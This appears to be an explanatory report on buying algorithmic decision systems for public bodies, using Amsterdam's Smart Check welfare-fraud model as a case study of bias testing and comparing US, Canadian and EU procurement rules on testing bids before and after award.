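The developers then reweighted the training examples. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western nationality. Among the other applicants, they did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of people with Western and non-Western nationalities. But it became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city hadn't checked.

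The live pilot was planned for April to July 2023, according to City of Amsterdam records in a public register, while Lighthouse Reports gives the dates as June to August. The model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations than before and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city stopped the project in November 2023.

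Investigations probably increased because the cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off could have fixed the problem. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain, even though it had the code and the city had chosen a type of model that people can read.

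Chance may be part of the reason. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 20% of men and 24.4% of women, a rate 22% higher. A test would need about 1,400 people of each sex to detect that difference reliably, almost twice as many as the pilot covered.

Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check is good evidence that a live pilot can reveal problems that earlier tests miss, and that a public body will sometimes act on them. But the city had built Smart Check itself, so it had no vendor to negotiate with or contract to end. It had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants, and the team wanted about another year to improve the model. A buyer would be in a similar position only if its contract let it leave after the pilot.

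The pilot also subjected some applicants to real investigations, which a silent trial on new applications would have avoided. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers, which would mean the city had nothing to compare it with. After the pilot, the city went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found their decisions biased.

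In March 2022, before the first results, a council representing welfare recipients had asked the city to stop, on grounds that better fairness results would not have addressed. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate.

European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records with the journalists, so they designed tests, the city ran them, and the journalists received only the totals. A town considering a vendor's model could run it on its own records in the same way. This arrangement requires trust, though, and Amsterdam couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

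### Choosing a model that people can read

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate effect for each input. This lets anyone look up how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised the score. Cynthia Rudin advises choosing this kind of model from the start.

Researchers disagree about whether using a readable model instead of a black box reduces accuracy. Rudin thinks it usually doesn't, at least for tables of meaningful facts, because many different models tend to fit such data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that a good one exists for every problem. The argument is weakest for images, sound and free text, where deep networks do much better than simple formulas. Rudin also accepts that building a good readable model can take more expertise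 and computing power than training a black box.

Rudin suggests that organisations offering a black box could be required to report how accurate a readable model would be. The town could ask for this in its call for bids and then test both models on its own claims, without having to settle the general dispute. If, for the same number of investigations, the black box found 62 of every 100 frauds and the readable model found 60, the town could decide whether finding two more in every 100 justified using a formula it couldn't inspect.

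A readable model can still be skewed, as Smart Check was, so the town would have to compare the groups either way.

### Where explanation tools help

Explanation tools are most useful after a test has found a gap. Once the town has traced most of the gap to the address, it can ask the vendor for a version that doesn't use the address and repeat the test before awarding the contract. The tools won't find every cause, though, and can miss a badly chosen label.

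This order also makes sense for a buyer with few specialists. Anyone with a spreadsheet can compare investigation rates, but interpreting an attribution takes someone who understands reference cases and correlated inputs. If the town can afford that person for only a few days, it should probably wait to hire them until it knows there is a gap to explain.

### What the rules secure

As of December 2026, the strongest of the main rules on testing before the award is in OMB's memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, which requires agencies to test bids as far as practicable. The rule applies to federal contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025. Vendors must also give the agency enough access and time for tests after the award, although the agency may let vendors run those tests if it monitors them closely.

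The memorandum has two large gaps. First, it excludes common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that suggests text. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that AI features added to software they already depended on were especially hard to refuse. Second, it covers an existing contract only when the agency renews or extends it. Its predecessor, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), required agencies to bring existing contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety into compliance by December 2024.

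OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it. An agency without access to the model's internals can do this by querying the system and observing its outputs. But the test is only required before deployment, so the agency may already have signed the contract.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) covers purchased language models. It defines "unbiased" as truthful and politically neutral, so a model could meet its requirements and still treat ethnic groups differently. When agencies call for bids, they must ask for the model's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The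 memorandum doesn't require agencies to test anything themselves, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to add the new terms to those contracts only where practicable, and can wait until they are about to extend them. The criticism of self-evaluation seems more serious for a buyer, given how little vendors disclosed in their FactSheets.

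GSA's new clause for language models, which allows the government to run automated bias assessments, took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the clause includes some changes industry groups had asked for. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued it as a departure from the usual regulations, before formal rulemaking. People who had commented on earlier drafts welcomed the clause, Will adds, but still worried about how it would work in practice. The government's rights under the clause come from the contract, so they help an agency only after the award.

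Other US rules limit what an agency can demand. Under the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, contracts for commercial products should, as far as practicable, contain only clauses that the law requires or that are standard in the trade. A right to audit a model for skew may not qualify. GAO notes that executive orders in 2025 directed agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable, so this limit now matters more. But it applies to contract clauses and wouldn't by itself prevent an agency from running a trial while comparing bids.

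Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment and set up tests for unintended bias before a system goes into production. Higher-impact systems also need a review by outside or independent experts. If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to access and test it. These are strong protections for the public, but they are tied to the system's launch, not to the choice of vendor.

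The EU's AI Act will require more from vendors before they sell. A model that helps decide who receives public benefits generally counts as high-risk. Its provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and must give customers instructions that include its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Public bodies must also assess such a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. These requirements do not give a potential buyer the right to test the model.

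EU buyers will also have to wait for the high-risk duties to apply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

| Rule | Before the award | After the award |
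|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-22 | Testing by the agency, as far as practicable | Regular testing under the contract |
| US memorandum on federal use of AI | No separate right to test bids | Testing of high-impact systems before use |
| US memorandum M-26-04 | Vendor's documents only | User reports of bad outputs |
| GSA clause | Nothing | Automated assessments and reports of changes |
| Canada's directive | No general right to test bids | Impact assessment and bias testing before launch |
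| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Provider's own checks and information, from December 2027 | Assessment of effects on rights before first use |

The US and Canadian rules in the table bind only federal bodies, so a town in either country would have to set its own terms. It could state in its call for bids that every shortlisted vendor must score the same sample of past claims on the town's computers, and that it will award points for low false-alarm rates and a small gap between groups.
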